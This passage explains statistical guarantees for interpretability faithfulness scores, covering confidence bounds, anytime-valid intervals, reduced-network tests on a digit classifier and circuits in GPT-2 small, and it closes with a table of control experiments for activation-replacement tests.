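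If a score lies between 0 and 1 and the sample size n is chosen in advance, the true average is within √(ln 40 / (2n)) of the measured one with at least 95% confidence. Keeping the error to at most 0.05 therefore requires 738 trials, and keeping it to at most 0.01 requires about 18,400. The guarantee fails if the researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good. Asiaee uses intervals that stay valid under repeated checking. The simplest kind is wider, at ±0.046 instead of ±0.019 after 5,000 trials. Another kind narrows when the results vary little, and in these experiments it supported the same conclusions with 10 to 30 times fewer trials.

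One test compared a network that reads handwritten digits with versions that kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer. Each trial swapped some of the remaining units' activations between two images, in the original and the reduced network alike, and checked whether the two still gave the same answer:

| How the 256 units were chosen | Agreement, 10% of units swapped | Agreement, 50% swapped |
|---|---|---|
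| Highest variance | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| At random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

With few swaps, both versions received a guarantee of at least 90% agreement, the first after 64 trials and the random one after 249, but neither did with many swaps. Whether a reduced network looks faithful can therefore depend on how severe the interventions are, and a random choice of units can also receive a guarantee.

Asiaee also tested five circuits in GPT-2 small that contained between 3 and 13 attention heads. All five were guaranteed to restore at least 95% of the model's ability to name the recipient, so the guarantee does not help choose between the circuit with 3 heads and the one with 13. Asiaee acknowledges this limit and describes the method as a way to estimate a score reliably, not to show that the explanation behind it is the right one. The guarantee also covers only the average over the chosen inputs and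 interventions, whereas the compact proofs bound accuracy over every input.

### Controls for a replacement test

Each control below repeats the replacement with one thing changed. The comparison with a rival theory works only if the two theories predict different values, as the Clock and the Pizza do, and if the researcher scores the outputs against the original network's outputs.

| Control | Expected result if the claim is right | Alternative it excludes |
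|---|---|---|
| Wrong but plausible values, such as the predicted values shuffled among inputs | Loss rises sharply | The network gets its answer elsewhere, and any values would do |
| Random changes as large as the gap between predicted and real activations | Loss rises more than with the predicted values | The readout ignores most changes of that size |
| Values for another input | The answer changes to the one the algorithm predicts | The neurons hold a signal that is the same on every input |
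| Unfamiliar inputs | The predicted values still work | The formula fits only the inputs used to find it |
| A rival theory's values | Outputs move further from the original network's | The rival accounts for the outputs equally well |
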